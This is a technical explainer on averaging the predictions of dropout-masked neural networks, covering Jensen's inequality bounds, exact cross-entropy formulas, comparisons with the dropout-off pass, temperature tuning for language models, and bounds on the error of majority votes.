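With more classes, the curvature depends on the direction in which the logits move. Let u be a unit vector with one entry per class. The curvature along u is the variance of its entries when a class is drawn from the network's predicted probabilities. Two entries of a unit vector differ by at most √2, and a variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, so the curvature is at most 1/2. The gain from averaging logits is therefore at most a quarter of the logit variance summed over the classes.

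The gain has no matching lower limit above zero, because the curvature of the loss approaches zero as a network becomes confident. If half the masks give z = 8 and half give z = 10, z has a variance of 1, but the loss hardly changes.

A better estimate uses the curvature at the mean prediction. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) studied noise in the inputs of logistic regression, a single-layer classifier. It approximated the extra loss from the noise by ½p(1 − p) times the variance of z, where p is the probability without noise. With Gaussian noise, the approximation was generally very accurate, though too high near p = 0.5 and too low for very confident predictions. In the two-unit network, where p is 0.88, the formula gives 0.26 instead of 0.29.

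#### Averaging probabilities

Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability given to the true class. Its second derivative, 1/p², is at least 1, so the gain from averaging probabilities is at least half the variance of p. No fixed multiple of the variance limits the gain from above, because 1/p² grows without bound as p approaches zero.

The gain in −log p from averaging depends on the relative spread of the probabilities. Suppose one mask gives the true class a probability of 0.5 and another gives it one in a million. The variance is 0.0625 and the gain is 5.9. If the second probability falls to one in a trillion, the variance hardly changes but the gain rises to 12.8. Masks that give 0.04 and 0.06 have the same gain, 0.02, as masks that give 0.4 and 0.6, although their variance is a hundred times smaller.

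The limits become much tighter if one replaces the curvature with a quantity that Liao and Berg (2017), in *Sharpening Jensen's Inequality*, define as

$$h(p) = \frac{L(p) - L(\bar p) - L'(\bar p)\,(p - \bar p)}{(p - \bar p)^2}.$$

The numerator of h is the height of the loss curve above its tangent at the mean prediction p̄. In the proof of Jensen's inequality, the gain is the mean of this height over the masks. The gain is therefore the mean of h(p_m)(p_m − p̄)², which lies between V times the smallest value of h and V times the largest. For −log p, h falls as p rises, so computing h at the lowest and highest probabilities gives both bounds.

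Liao and Berg tested their method on 100 random numbers between 10 and 100. Dividing these by 100 turns them into probabilities between 0.1 and 1 without changing the gain in −log p, which is 0.14. Their limits on the gain are 0.07 and 0.29, while the curvature limits are 0.03 and 3.08. The difference between the methods is much larger when a mask gives a probability near zero. In the three-mask example, where the gain is 0.91, Liao and Berg's limits are 0.18 and 1.28, while the curvature limits are 0.11 and 278.

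Their upper bound still goes to infinity as the smallest probability goes to zero, but only logarithmically. *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) applies the method to dropout and has to assume that every mask gives the correct answer at least some fixed positive probability. Later work uses more than the variance. *Automatically Bounding the Taylor Remainder Series* (2022) describes an extension to polynomials of any even degree, whose bounds can be made arbitrarily tight for smooth enough functions on a bounded range. *Tight Bounds for Jensen's Gap with Applications to Variational Inference* (2025) also improves on simple low-order bounds by using higher moments. For dropout, these bounds mainly help explain what the gain depends on, because anyone with the masks' predictions and the label can compute the gain directly.

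### Exact formulas for cross-entropy

Cross-entropy equals A(z) − z_y, where A(z) = log(e^{z₁} + … + e^{z_C}) and z_y is the logit of the true class. If one averages the logits, the term z_y contributes the same amount to the average member loss as to the loss of the average. It cancels, and

$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}_m\bigl[A(z_m)\bigr] - A(\bar z).$$

No label appears in this formula, so the gain from averaging logits is the same whichever class is true. Averaging probabilities has no such property, as the two-unit network shows:

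| True class | Average member loss | Loss after averaging logits (gain) | Loss after averaging probabilities (gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.13 (0.29) | 0.31 (0.11) |
| B | 2.42 | 2.13 (0.29) | 1.33 (1.09) |

The gain from averaging logits also measures disagreement, in a way that resembles the variance. Let p̃ be the renormalised geometric mean of the masks' probabilities. As shown earlier, the gain is −log Z, where Z is the sum of the geometric means before rescaling. Since log p̃_k is the mean of log p_{m,k} minus log Z, the gain is also the mean over the masks of log(p̃_k/p_{m,k}), for any class k. Since this holds for every class, it also holds for the average over classes with weights p̃_k:

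$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}_m\Bigl[\sum_k \tilde p_k \log\frac{\tilde p_k}{p_{m,k}}\Bigr] = \mathbb{E}_m\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p \,\|\, p_m)\bigr].$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected extra cross-entropy from predicting p_m when outcomes follow p̃. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. In the two-unit network, the divergences from the average to the four masked networks are 0.04, 0.24, 0.83 and 0.07, with a mean of 0.29.

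Heskes proved this formula for weighted combinations of probability models in *Selecting weighting factors in logarithmic opinion pools*. Heskes also showed that if the members are close together, the gain is about half the mean divergence between two random members. That estimate is 0.30 in the two-unit network, though its members are not especially close.

*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) places this result and the ambiguity decomposition in one framework. For each loss in a broad family, it defines a matching average. This is the prediction that, when treated as the true answer, gives the members the lowest mean loss. That lowest mean loss is the gain from averaging, and it does not depend on the label. The matching average is the ordinary mean for squared error and the renormalised geometric mean for cross-entropy, as Neyman and Roughgarden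 also found. It need not have the lowest loss on the real labels, and Wood and colleagues do not claim that it performs better than other averages.

#### The ordinary mean and the best mask

When one averages K masks' probabilities, the gain in cross-entropy is the logarithm of a ratio, the ordinary mean of the true class's probabilities divided by their geometric mean before rescaling. This can be arbitrarily large because a single probability near zero pulls the geometric mean towards zero, while the ordinary mean always keeps at least 1/K of the largest probability. It follows that

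$$-\log \bar p_K \;\le\; -\log p_{\text{best}} + \log K,$$

where p_best is the highest probability that any of the K masks gives to the true class. The loss of the average is therefore at most the best mask's loss plus log K, which is 0.69 for two masks, 2.30 for ten and 3.91 for fifty. Razafindralambo and colleagues rely on the same fact, that the largest of several positive numbers is never more than their sum, to show that the rescaling constant of a power mean is at most K.

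The penalty reaches log K only if all the other masks give the true class zero probability. A more realistic limit depends on the share of masks that do well. If half of them give the true class a probability of at least 0.9, the average gives it at least 0.45, so its loss is at most 0.80, regardless of the number of masks or how bad the other half are.

Unlike averaging probabilities, averaging logits does not limit the loss caused by one mask that gives the correct outcome a very low probability. Heskes notes that if one member gives an outcome zero probability, the combined probability is also zero. If two masks give the correct outcome probabilities of 0.5 and one in a million, the loss is 6.9 when averaging logits and 1.4 when averaging probabilities.

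### Simple ceilings

A loss that is never negative cannot fall by more than its starting value. If the masked networks have an average cross-entropy of 0.05 on some dataset, averaging their predictions can lower it by at most 0.05, however much the networks disagree. Averaging can therefore reduce the loss only slightly when the networks already do well with units missing.

The gain in squared error on probabilities has another upper limit. Each mask gives a probability p between 0 and 1, so p² ≤ p and, as Baldi and Sadowski point out, the variance of p across masks is at most p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average probability. This bound is never more than 1/4. The gain in the halved Brier score equals the variance, so it can reach 1/4 only if half the masks give a probability of 0 and the other half give 1. If the average probability is 0.95, the gain is at most 0.0475.

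### Gains that only remove added noise

A large gain does not mean that the mask average is a good predictor. The masks themselves create the variance, and one can increase it at will by dropping more units. For a linear output layer with weights w_j, hidden activations h_j and dropout on the hidden units only,

$$V = \frac{1-p}{p}\sum_j (w_j h_j)^2,$$

where p is the keep probability. In the two-unit network the products w_j h_j are 2 and −1, so the sum is 5. With a true value of 4, changing the drop rate of this fixed network has the following effect:

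| Drop rate | Average member loss | Loss of the mask average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.56 | 4 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 90% | 49 | 4 | 45 |

The gain at a 90% drop rate is 81 times the gain at 10%, but the averaged prediction is 2 at every rate, so all of the extra gain comes from the masked networks getting worse. Baldi and Sadowski's analysis of training has the same structure. For one linear unit, they show that dropout training minimises, in expectation, the error of the ensemble average plus a variance term for each input.

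In the single-layer classifiers that Wager and colleagues study, the expected loss with noise is the loss without noise plus a penalty that does not depend on the label. Averaging the logits removes this penalty, leaving only the loss without noise. The whole gain therefore comes from removing the loss that the masks added, and one pass with dropout off achieves the same result.

*Pushing the bounds of dropout* measured how this noise affects trained networks by keeping the weights fixed and multiplying the dropout rate at evaluation by factors from 0 to 1. As the rate increased, and with it the variance among the masks, the cross-entropy on the training data rose at every step, from 2.731 with dropout off to 2.878 at the full rate. Other datasets gave very similar results.

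Comparing gains between different networks can mislead for a similar reason. Wood and colleagues trained bagged ensembles on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using networks with 20 or 100 hidden units. The smaller networks disagreed more, so their ensemble gained more from averaging. The ensemble of larger networks still had the lower cross-entropy, because its members were better individually.

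In deeper networks, masks can shift the mean output as well as add noise around the dropout-off prediction. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) proves that in networks with rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, the difference between the expected loss with dropout and the loss without it can depend on the label.

For example, suppose such a unit receives the inputs 1 and −1, which cancel, so it outputs 0 with dropout off. If each input is kept with probability 0.5, the unit outputs 2 when only the positive input survives and 0 in the other three cases, so its mean output is 0.5 and the variance is 0.75. For every true value y, averaging the outputs over masks gives a squared error 0.75 lower than the mean squared error of the individual masked networks. That mean exceeds the squared error with dropout off by 1 − y, so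 it is higher if y is 0 (1 instead of 0) and lower if y is 2 (3 instead of 4). When y is 2, averaging lowers the error further, to 2.25.

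## Does the average beat the same network with dropout switched off?

Jensen's inequality compares the mask average with a randomly chosen masked network, but the usual alternative to averaging is to turn dropout off. The mask average has no general advantage over the network with dropout off, because which one has the lower loss depends on where the target lies. For squared error, a short calculation shows which one does.

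### An exact test for squared error

Let f be the output with dropout off, y the target and f + b the mean output over all masks, so that b is the shift that averaging causes. The loss of the mask average minus the loss of the dropout-off pass is

$$(f + b - y)^2 - (f - y)^2 = b^2 - 2b\,(y - f).$$

Averaging lowers the error if and only if the shift it causes, b, moves the prediction f towards the target y by less than twice the original error, |y − f|.

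Suppose the network predicts f = 1.0 with dropout off, and averaging over masks shifts the prediction by b = 0.2, to 1.2. If the target is 1.5, averaging lowers the squared error from 0.25 to 0.09. If the target is 1.0, averaging raises it from 0 to 0.04. The two predictions have equal error when the target is 1.1, halfway between them.

The mask variance V does not appear in this test, so an average over masks can have much lower error than the individual masked networks and still do worse than the network with dropout off. V matters only because a real average uses a finite number of masks, K, which adds V/K to its expected squared error. With a target of 1.5, averaging over all masks gives a squared error 0.16 lower than the dropout-off pass. If V is 0.8, averaging over only five masks adds 0.8/5 = 0.16, which cancels that reduction, so the average needs more than five masks to beat the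 dropout-off pass in expectation.

Over a whole dataset, the shift b varies from input to input, and averaging lowers the loss if the mean of b(y − f) is more than half the mean of b². If the shifts are unrelated to the errors, so that the products b(y − f) average to zero, averaging raises the loss by the mean of b². Averaging over masks that disagree therefore helps only if the shift they cause is related to the network's errors with dropout off.

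### Where the shift comes from

The dropout-off pass uses the mean of the masked weights, so the shift b is the difference between the mean of the outputs and the output at the mean weights. It depends on how the output curves as the weights change. Write r_j for the random factor that multiplies the activation of unit j, or equivalently its outgoing weights. It has a mean of 1 and a variance of (1 − p)/p. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

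$$b \approx \frac{1-p}{2p}\sum_j \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial r_j^2}.$$

The first-order terms vanish because each r_j averages to 1, and the mixed terms vanish because the factors are independent. Upward curvature moves the average above the dropout-off output, and downward curvature moves it below. A higher drop rate makes the estimated shift larger. In the two-unit network from the start, the probability of class A is σ(z), which curves downward for positive z. The formula estimates a shift of −0.20, while the true shift is −0.14, from 0.88 to 0.74.

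In a network made only of linear units, b is zero, however many layers it has. The output is a sum over all the paths from the inputs to the output unit, and each path contributes a product of weights and random factors. Because the factors are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means, which is 1. Baldi and Sadowski prove this layer by layer. Some recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, reuse the same mask at every step, so the same factor can appear twice on a path and the factors are no longer independent. At p = 0.5, r_j² averages 2 instead of 1, and b is generally not zero even if every unit is linear.

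The Taylor formula does not work for rectified linear units because their curvature is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. Baldi and Sadowski instead treat the total input to such a unit as roughly Gaussian across masks, with mean μ and standard deviation s. The mean output is then higher than the output with dropout off by 0.40s when μ is zero, but by only 0.008s when μ is 2s above or below zero, so the shift comes mostly from units near their threshold. For the unit with inputs 1 and −1 in the previous section, s is 1.41 and the approximation gives a shift of 0.56, compared with a true shift of 0.5.

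Baldi and Sadowski also describe the errors in a population of rectified linear units as roughly Gaussian around zero. This cannot be right for the units themselves, because the rectified linear function is convex and so, by Jensen's inequality, its mean output is never below its output at the mean input. These errors can cancel only in the next layer, where some units have positive weights and others have negative ones.

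Max pooling, which many image classifiers use to shrink their layers, can cause a much larger shift. It passes on only the largest of several neighbouring activations. If four neighbours all have an activation of 1, the output with dropout off is 1. With dropout at p = 0.5, each neighbour becomes 0 or 2, and the largest is 2 unless the mask drops all four. The mean output is therefore 2 × 15/16 = 1.875, almost twice the output with dropout off.

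### When the dropout-off pass is itself an average

If dropout acts only on the last hidden layer, the logits are linear in the random factors. The dropout-off pass then equals the renormalised geometric mean of the masked networks' probabilities. Baldi and Sadowski prove this for a logistic unit, which applies the sigmoid function, and extend it to softmax. The softmax proof takes four steps:

1. Under mask m, the log-probability of class k is z_{m,k} − A(z_m), where A(z) is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits.
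2. Averaging over the masks gives the logarithm of the geometric mean, which is z̄_k − 𝔼ₘ[A(z_m)].
3. The second term is the same for every class, so it cancels when we rescale the geometric means to sum to one. What remains is the softmax of the mean logits z̄.
4. Because the logits are linear in the random factors and each factor averages to 1, z̄ is the vector of logits with dropout off.

Only step 4 requires the logits to be linear. It works for any distribution of masks, and also for Gaussian noise in the output weights. Baldi and Sadowski show that, apart from constants, the logistic function is the only function with values between 0 and 1 that turns the mean input into the renormalised geometric mean of the outputs.

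Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so in these networks Jensen's inequality also applies to the dropout-off pass. When Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout, they pointed out that in a network with one hidden layer and a softmax output, the dropout-off pass gives the correct answer a higher log-probability than the masked networks do on average, unless all of them make identical predictions. The same holds for squared error if the output units are linear. In that case b is zero and the mask average is identical to the dropout-off pass, so there is no reason to compute the average.

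For classifiers in these networks, the dropout-off pass gives the geometric mean of the predictions under different masks, while the mask average is their arithmetic mean. Baldi and Sadowski note that, with two classes, the geometric mean is more extreme whenever all the masks favour the same class. This again follows from Jensen's inequality, because log(p/(1 − p)) is convex for p above one half. The dropout-off pass is therefore at least as confident as the mask average on such inputs, so its cross-entropy is lower if the favoured class is correct and higher if it is wrong.

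The two-unit network gives class A a probability of 0.88 with dropout off and 0.74 when averaged over masks. Over many inputs with predictions like these, the dropout-off pass has the lower mean cross-entropy if class A is correct for more than 82% of inputs, and the mask average has the lower one if class A is correct less often.

### An estimate for deeper networks

For networks with several layers of logistic hidden units, Baldi and Sadowski apply the theorem to one unit at a time. They approximate a unit's mean output by its renormalised geometric mean, which is exactly the logistic function of the unit's mean input. This mean input is the weighted sum of the mean outputs in the layer below. Repeating the calculation from the first layer to the last gives the same output as running the network with dropout switched off, so the only error comes from approximating the mean outputs by renormalised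 geometric means.

To estimate this error, let E be the mean of a unit's output over the masks and V its variance. Expanding around an output of one half gives a geometric mean of about E − V for the output O and about 1 − E − V for its complement, 1 − O. Rescaling these to sum to one gives

$$E - \frac{E - V}{1 - 2V} = \frac{V(1 - 2E)}{1 - 2V}.$$

The estimated error is zero if E is one half. It is also small if E is close to 0 or 1, because V cannot exceed E(1 − E). Baldi and Sadowski use this limit on V to show that the estimate is at most 2E(1 − E)|1 − 2E|, which is never more than 0.19.

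That limit applies only to the estimate, so the true error can be larger. Suppose two equally likely masks give a logistic unit inputs of 20 and −2. Its mean output is 0.56, but its output at the mean input of 9 is 0.9999. The error is 0.44, while the limit on the estimate is 0.06. In the two-unit network, the formula gives a difference of 0.05 between the two means, but the actual difference is 0.14. The approximation is good when the outputs stay near one half or hardly change from mask to mask. Baldi and Sadowski acknowledge that it can fail when a few masks produce extreme outputs.

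They also tested it on a classifier with four hidden layers of 1,200 units each, trained on MNIST. For a fixed input, they drew 10,000 masks and compared each unit's mean activation with its activation with dropout off. The difference grew very slowly from layer to layer, and only in active units. They attribute this to the errors behaving like small random noise and partly canceling when the next layer adds them up. This is good evidence that the two predictions were close in that network, but it does not show which had the lower loss.

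### Comparisons of classification error

Most published comparisons count wrong answers, so the squared-error test does not apply to them. On MNIST, Srivastava and colleagues had to average the predictions of about 50 masked networks to match the error rate of the dropout-off pass. Larger averages were slightly better, but by much less than one standard deviation.

Warde-Farley and colleagues removed the sampling noise by using networks small enough to run under every possible mask. Each had two hidden layers of ten rectified linear units, which makes 2²⁰, or about a million, masks. They trained 50 such networks on each of seven two-class problems:

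- four pairs of MNIST digits, such as 1 and 7;
- two pairs of forest types;
- an artificial problem with only 100 training points.

The dropout-off pass and the exact geometric mean did not differ significantly in error rate on any of the seven problems. The error rates of the geometric and ordinary means were never more than 0.75 percentage points apart, but on easy problems a small absolute difference can be a large relative one. Relative differences were larger on the artificial problem than on the others, where they reached about 20%. The design slightly favoured the dropout-off pass, because Warde-Farley and colleagues used its error on held-out data to decide when to stop training.

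Gal and Ghahramani found a much larger difference in convolutional networks, which apply the same small sets of weights at every position in an image. They trained LeNet, an early convolutional network, with dropout after every layer, including the convolutional layers that feed into pooling. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network did very badly with dropout off. When they averaged its predictions over 50 masks, it beat versions with dropout only near the output or with none. They suspected that pooling was responsible, which fits the calculation above.

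Dropout in every layer does not always cause this failure. Rota Bulò, Porzi and Kontschieder (2016), in *Dropout Distillation*, also trained a LeNet with dropout after every layer except the output. Its error on MNIST was 0.51% with dropout off and 0.49% with the mask average. They made this comparison on seven networks in all and found larger differences in those with several dropout layers.

At the other extreme, *Dropout Inference with Non-Uniform Weight Scaling* (Yang and Jain, 2022) used dropout only immediately before the output layer, where the dropout-off pass gives exactly the geometric mean of the masked networks' predictions. Over eight training runs on each dataset, averaging over masks and switching dropout off gave the same average error rate to two decimal places. The table gives the test errors from the three studies that published exact figures.

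| Study | Dataset and network | Dropout off | Mask average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rota Bulò and colleagues | MNIST, LeNet, one dropout layer | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| | MNIST, LeNet, dropout throughout | 0.51% | 0.49% |
| | CIFAR-10, Quick, dropout throughout | 18.15% | 16.78% |
| | CIFAR-10, All Convolutional | 11.20% | 10.60% |
| | CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 11.16% | 11.04% |
| | CIFAR-100, All Convolutional | 32.46% | 30.99% |
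| | CIFAR-100, Network in Network | 35.28% | 35.05% |
| Gal and Ghahramani | CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 10.43% | 10.27% |
| | CIFAR-10, Deeply Supervised Network | 9.37% | 9.32% |
| | The same, with altered copies of images added | 7.95% | 7.71% |
| Yang and Jain | CIFAR-10, small residual network | 9.98% | 9.98% |
| | Fashion-MNIST (clothing), small residual network | 8.37% | 8.37% |

The mask average never has the higher error in this table, but most of the differences are small. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a difference of 0.05 percentage points is five images. Gal and Ghahramani call their three improvements statistically significant, but their standard deviations come from repeating the random masks on one trained network, so they don't measure how the results would vary if the network were trained again. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, they saw no improvement and speculate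 that so much training data may already prevent overfitting.

These are also small networks by current standards. In transformers, the networks behind today's language models, switching dropout on at test time can reduce accuracy.

#### Getting the benefit in one pass

Where the mask average is better, part of its advantage may come from a flaw in the dropout-off pass that can be fixed without averaging at test time. Rota Bulò and colleagues tried to fix it by training a second network, with the same structure and starting weights, to imitate the average. At each step they showed it an unlabelled image and adjusted it to bring its prediction closer to that of one randomly masked copy of the original network. They prove that, for their loss, imitating random masks has the same optimum as imitating the average.

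The imitation needs one pass per prediction. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the Quick network's error from 18.15% to 17.20%, about 70% of the improvement from averaging 100 masks. For the All Convolutional network on CIFAR-100, it achieved about a quarter of the improvement from averaging.

Yang and Jain kept the trained weights and changed only their scaling, fitting a separate factor for each unit feeding the output layer instead of one factor for all, while keeping the mean factor the same. The resulting errors, 9.83% on CIFAR-10 and 8.18% on Fashion-MNIST, were lower than those of both the ordinary dropout-off pass and the mask average. The improvements are smaller than the variation between training runs, but Yang and Jain describe them as consistent across the eight runs.

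### Lowering the dropout rate at test time

Multiplying every drop rate by a number between 0 and 1 at test time gives a range of predictors, from the dropout-off pass at 0 to the usual mask average at 1. In the squared-error example, where f is 1.0 and b is 0.2, suppose the target is 1.08. The dropout-off pass has a squared error of 0.0064 and the mask average has 0.0144. A lower rate that moved the prediction only half as far, to 1.1, would have an error of 0.0004, lower than both.

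The best drop rate depends on the data. For squared error, the best single multiple of the shifts b is the mean of b(y − f) divided by the mean of b². The full average, which uses a multiple of 1, beats the dropout-off pass if this ratio is above one half, but it is the best choice only if the ratio is exactly 1. Lowering the drop rate has approximately the same effect as using a smaller multiple. In the Taylor formula, reducing the rate from 50% to 40% cuts the shift by a third.

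*Pushing the bounds of dropout* gives a theoretical reason to consider all these predictors. Dropout training minimises the average member loss, which for cross-entropy is an upper bound on the loss of every power mean of order 0 to 1. Training therefore lowers a bound on all their losses at once, and one can choose among them afterwards using held-out data. The paper argues that lowering the dropout rate tightens the bound, because the masks disagree less, and that the dropout-off pass should fit the training data best. On this view, dropout training really optimises the dropout-off pass, and calling that pass a fast approximation to the mask average is misleading.

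The argument assumes that lowering the rate leaves the expected predictions nearly unchanged (b is negligible). The paper acknowledges that they can change and offers no remedy. In the example with a rectified linear unit and a target of 2, the dropout-off pass had a squared error of 4 while the masked networks averaged 3, so the dropout-off loss can exceed the average member loss. The evidence that the dropout-off pass fits best is therefore experimental, and comes from the steady rise in training loss with the dropout rate described earlier.

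### Language models and temperature

A better fit to the training data does not guarantee better predictions on new data, where the results differ between tasks. On MNIST, the dropout-off pass had a lower cross-entropy (0.070) than the geometric mean (0.088) or the ordinary mask average (0.100). Averaging was better on language modelling, the task of predicting the next word or character of a text.

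*Pushing the bounds of dropout* tested recurrent networks from earlier work, without retraining them, on two word-level datasets, Penn Treebank and Wikitext-2. It reports perplexity, the exponential of the mean cross-entropy per word, and lower is better. A perplexity of 60 means the same uncertainty as a uniform choice among 60 words. The paper also tuned a softmax temperature for each predictor on held-out text.

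| Predictor (test perplexity) | Penn Treebank | With tuned temperature | Wikitext-2 | With tuned temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout off | 58.6 | 56.0 | 65.9 | 64.5 |
| Geometric mean, full dropout rate | 57.4 | 56.5 | 65.6 | 64.9 |
| Mask average, full dropout rate | 56.5 | 56.3 | 65.5 | 64.9 |
| Mask average, 80% of the rate | 55.3 | 55.3 | 63.7 | 63.7 |

At the default temperature, the mask average beats the dropout-off pass on both datasets. Tuning the temperature of the dropout-off pass reverses this result. On Penn Treebank, the tuned pass reaches 56.0, which is better than the full-rate average whether or not the average's temperature is also tuned, and it needs only one pass per prediction.

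The paper's explanation is that averaging smooths the predictions, moving probability from likely words to unlikely ones. A higher temperature does the same, which would explain why adjusting the temperature helps the dropout-off pass a lot but the mask average very little. For one version of the mask average, the best temperature was slightly below 1, so averaging had smoothed the predictions a little too much.

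Smoothing should help mainly with rare words, because cross-entropy penalises a network heavily for giving the correct word a very low probability. The paper tested this by grouping the words of Penn Treebank by frequency. On held-out text, averaging at the full rate lowered the cross-entropy of the rarest words from 9.20 to 8.97 but raised that of the most frequent words from 1.58 to 1.68. On the training text, averaging raised the cross-entropy of both groups.

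This is better evidence for the direction of the proposed effect than for its size. Weighting the groups by their number of words gives an overall held-out cross-entropy of about 4.12 with dropout off and 4.13 for the mask average, so the gain on rare words does not outweigh the loss on frequent ones. But elsewhere the paper reports 4.11 and 4.08 for the same comparison, which is a clear benefit from averaging.

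The explanation for MNIST is weaker. The paper suggests that smoothing is unnecessary there because each digit is as common in the test data as in the training data, but a network can be overconfident even when the class frequencies match. A simpler possibility is that a digit classifier is right so often that its confident predictions are justified, as in the calculation with the 82% threshold. MNIST results with a tuned temperature would have helped to test this, but the paper gives none.

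Temperature smoothing does not account for the best result in the table either. With 80% of the training dropout rate, the mask average reaches 55.3 on Penn Treebank and 63.7 on Wikitext-2, and the dropout-off pass remains at least 0.7 and 0.8 points worse at any temperature. The remaining advantage may come from averaging softening predictions more where the masks disagree more, whereas a temperature treats every prediction the same way, but the experiments do not test this.

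The size of the advantage on Penn Treebank is also uncertain. The paper's text gives 55.7 as the best result with the original weights and 55.3 only after retuning the training settings, but its table lists 55.3 without mentioning retuning. If 55.7 is the right figure for the network in the table, the advantage over the tuned dropout-off pass shrinks to 0.3 points. But the mask average might have done better at a rate below 80%, which was the lowest rate the paper listed for it and the best on both datasets.

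## Why can averaging lower classification accuracy?

Jensen's inequality doesn't guarantee that averaging improves accuracy, because classification error is not convex. With two classes, the error is a step function that drops from 1 to 0 where the true class's probability passes one half. Averaging can move that probability across one half in either direction, so it can lower accuracy as well as raise it.

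This happens with the three masks that give the true class probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.01. Two of the three are right, so the masks' average classification error is 1/3. Their average probability is 0.343, which gives the wrong class, so the error of the mask average is 1. Averaging still lowers the cross-entropy, as shown earlier, because it softens the third mask's very confident mistake. Classification error counts 0.01 and 0.49 as equally wrong, so it reflects only the loss of the two narrowly correct answers.

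If the other class is the true one, the same masks give it probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.99. Two of the three predictions are wrong, but their average of 0.657 is right, so averaging lowers the error from 2/3 to 0. Over many inputs with predictions like these, averaging improves accuracy if the confident mask is right more than half the time, and reduces it if that mask is right less than half the time.

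### Majority votes

Another option is to let each mask vote for its top class and predict the class with the most votes. This ignores how confident the masks are, so the two correct masks determine the prediction in the first case above. But voting can also lower accuracy. The table shows how often a majority of K independent masks is right on a single two-class input, depending on the share of all masks that are right on it.

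| Masks that vote | 60% of all masks are right | 40% of all masks are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Voting thus pushes the prediction for each input towards being always right or always wrong. Let w be the share of masks that give the wrong class for an input. With very many masks, voting lowers the error rate on that input from w to 0 if w is below one half, but raises it from w to 1 if w is above one half.

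The effect of voting on test-set accuracy depends on how many inputs most masks get right and how many most masks get wrong. Suppose all masks are right on the same half of the inputs, and 45% of masks are right on each input in the other half. A random mask then has an accuracy of 72.5%, but the vote of many masks has an accuracy of 50%. If the 45% rises to 55%, the random mask's accuracy rises to 77.5% and the vote's rises to 100%.

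With more than two classes, the vote can be right even when most masks give the wrong class. If 40% of masks give the true class and the other 60% are split evenly over nine wrong classes, each wrong class gets less than 7% of the vote and the true class wins. The same can happen when a language model answers a question several times and returns its most common answer.

### A vote errs at most twice as often as its members

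The damage from voting has a limit. If the vote is wrong on an input, at least half of the masks must be wrong on it, because a class with more than half of the votes cannot lose. So w is at least 1/2, and 2w is at least 1. If the vote is right, its error is 0, which is also no more than 2w. The vote's error is therefore at most 2w on every input, and averaging over the inputs gives

$$\text{error rate of the vote} \;\le\; 2 \times \text{average member error rate}.$$

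Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020) derive this standard result from Markov's inequality in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*. The result holds for any number of classes and any set of voters.

Some ensembles reach the factor of two. Suppose exactly half of the masks are wrong on 10% of the inputs, and every mask is right on the rest. The average member then has an error rate of 5%, while the vote has an error rate of 10% if a tie counts as an error. Without ties, the ratio can get arbitrarily close to two. For example, if 51% of the masks are wrong on those inputs, the average member's error rate is 5.1% and the vote's is 10%.

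The factor of two applies to votes but not to averages of probabilities. In the three-mask example, the error of the average is three times the average member error, and the ratio can be much larger. If 49 masks give the true class 0.51 and one gives it 0, the average is 0.4998. The mask average is wrong although 98% of the masks are right, so its error is 50 times the average error of the 50 masks.

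*Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, 2015) gives a version of the bound that covers averaged scores, but it replaces the members' classification error with a linear loss. When the scores are probabilities, this loss is 1 − p, where p is the probability of the true class. The error rate of the mask average is therefore at most twice the mean probability that the masks give to wrong classes.

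Cross-entropy also limits the error rate. Whenever the mask average is wrong, it gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy on that input is at least log 2, or about 0.69. Its error rate is therefore at most its mean cross-entropy divided by 0.69. For example, a mean cross-entropy of 0.10 means an error rate of at most about 14%. Averaging lowers this upper bound relative to the average member's, even when it raises the error rate itself.

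### Tighter bounds from disagreement

The factor-two bound uses only the average member error rate, so it ignores whether the masks fail on the same inputs or different ones. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) points out that differences in where voters fail are the reason to combine them at all. Two later bounds take these differences into account.

Masegosa and colleagues replace 2w with 4w², which is also at least 1 whenever w is at least 1/2. The mean of w² over the inputs is the probability that two independently drawn masks are both wrong on the same random input, which they call the *tandem loss*. The vote's error rate is therefore at most four times the tandem loss.

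With two classes, one can also write this bound in terms of disagreement. Let e be the average member error rate and d the probability that two random masks choose different classes. The masks disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right, which has probability 2w(1 − w) on a given input. The tandem loss is therefore e − d/2, and

$$\text{error rate of the vote} \;\le\; 4e - 2d.$$

This is lower than 2e if d exceeds e, that is, if two masks disagree more often than one mask errs. Measuring d requires no labels.

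Germain and colleagues study the *C-bound*, which uses the same two quantities more efficiently. Its derivation for two classes takes three steps:

1. Define the margin on an input as the share of masks that are right minus the share that are wrong, 1 − 2w. The vote is wrong only if the margin is zero or negative.
2. Over the inputs, the margin has mean 1 − 2e and mean square 1 − 2d.
3. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, a quantity with a positive mean is zero or negative with a probability of at most its variance divided by its mean square.

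The variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean, so for e below one half,

$$\text{error rate of the vote} \;\le\; 1 - \frac{(1-2e)^2}{1-2d}.$$

The table compares the bounds for three ensembles, each with very many masks and an average member error rate of 20%. Ties count as errors.

| Where the masks are wrong | Disagreement d | Factor-two bound | Second-order bound | C-bound | Actual error of the vote |
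|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of them on 40% of inputs, none on the rest | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| All of them on the same 20% of inputs | 0% | 40% | 80% | 64% | 20% |
| A fifth of them on every input | 32% | 40% | 16% | 0% | 0% |

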